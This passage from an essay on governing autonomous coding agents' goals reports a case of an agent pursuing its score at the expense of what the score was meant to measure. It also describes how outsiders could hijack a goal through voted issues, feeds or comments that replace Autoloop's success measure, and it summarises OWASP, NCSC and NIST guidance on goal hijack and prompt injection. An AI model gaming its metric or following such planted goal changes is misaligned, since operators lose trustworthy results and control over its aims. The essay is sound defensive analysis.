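A person can approve each new goal before the agent starts on it. This should stop goals that are plainly outside the agent's purpose, and it makes someone responsible for the choice, but the agent has to wait for an answer each time.

The protection that human approval gives depends on how carefully people review. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Those approvals may all have been correct, but they give people little practice at refusing. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

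Rare problems are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people searched images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing an agent's goals is a different task, but bad goals would presumably be rare too.

These findings favour asking people about a few goals instead of many actions. In the spring of 2026, yoyo had two slots per session for ordinary users' issues and ran about three sessions a day, so a reviewer would have had at most about six of these issues to check each day, plus the sponsors'. But the reviewer would see the same accurate request and votes as the agent. Each post about the marsh is also reasonable to include in a summary. A monthly tally of the places mentioned would be more likely to reveal the owner's influence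 than another approval button.

### Autoloop sets the goal in advance

Another approach is to set the agent's goals outside the feed. *Autoloop*, a research prototype from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, runs an agent on a schedule to improve a software project. It works from "programs", each of which states a goal in plain English, lists the files the agent may change, and gives a command that produces a numerical score.

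GitHub Next's *Autoloop* runs every six hours by default, according to its README. Each time, it picks the most overdue program, reads its history, makes one change and runs the scoring command. If the score has improved, it saves the change to a separate branch. Otherwise it discards the change and records what it tried. A person decides when to merge the branch into the main project.

| Decision | yoyo | Autoloop |
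|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | The owner writes it | Whoever writes the program |
| Next task | The agent picks, partly from issues selected by votes, sponsorship and chance | The schedule picks the most overdue program |
| How to do it | The agent | The agent, within the listed files |
| What counts as success | Tests and a second agent's review | The program's score |
| Final acceptance | Automatic | A person merges |

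In yologdev's design, the agent "picks improvements" for itself. Autoloop doesn't give its agent that choice. Its schedule doesn't depend on popularity, so a stranger's popular request can't change which program runs next.

However, a person doesn't necessarily set the goal. GitHub Next writes that the program's author will be "you (or more likely, your agent)". If that agent got the idea from a feed, outsiders have influenced the goal before Autoloop starts, and Autoloop will pursue it as written.

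Outsiders may also be able to influence the work later. People can start a program by opening a labelled issue, and the agent reads comments on that issue before each attempt. A command in a comment can replace the measure of success. The README doesn't specify who may add the label or whose comments count, so an operator with a public repository should check the permissions before relying on the goal to stay fixed. Horton's */goooooooal!* describes a related GitHub Next tool that also starts from a labelled issue and works until it meets the issue's success criteria.

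The agent still decides what to try, how to interpret the goal and which lessons to keep. It can also pursue the score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The person who merges the branch may catch this, but human reviewers can miss it.

Fixed goals prevent anyone from bringing the agent a problem its owner hasn't thought of. GitHub Next avoids this limitation when developing Autoloop itself. It refuses code from outsiders but asks them to have an agent write a detailed issue, which GitHub Next's own agents then implement. Autoloop's development is therefore open to suggestions in much the same way as yoyo's.

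### What official guidance covers

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, put "agent goal hijack" first in its December 2025 list for agentic applications. The entry covers injected commands as well as other ways to manipulate an agent's objectives and choice of tasks, including poisoned data. OWASP recommends making an agent's goals explicit and requiring human approval to change them.

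Government bodies have focused more on planted instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage it can do. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on securing agents. Its examples of risk included prompt injection, poisoned models, and agents that pursue the wrong objective even when no one has attacked them.

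In *The Agentic Kill Chain* (2026), Piccardo, Italiano and Martino distinguish the planted text from the damage it does to an agent's goals and plans. They propose checking why an agent is making a request as well as who is making it, since a hijacked agent still has valid credentials. They illustrate this check with an invented case of financial fraud but don't measure how well it would work. In their model, too, the attack begins with text meant to corrupt the agent's reasoning.

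The guesthouse owner's posts contain no such text, and the club's agent still has the goal its operator approved, which is to summarise local sightings. Requiring approval for changed goals would suit Autoloop, where somebody has to edit a program to change its direction. It would do little to protect yoyo, because yoyo's goal of rivalling Claude Code stays the same whichever requests win the vote.
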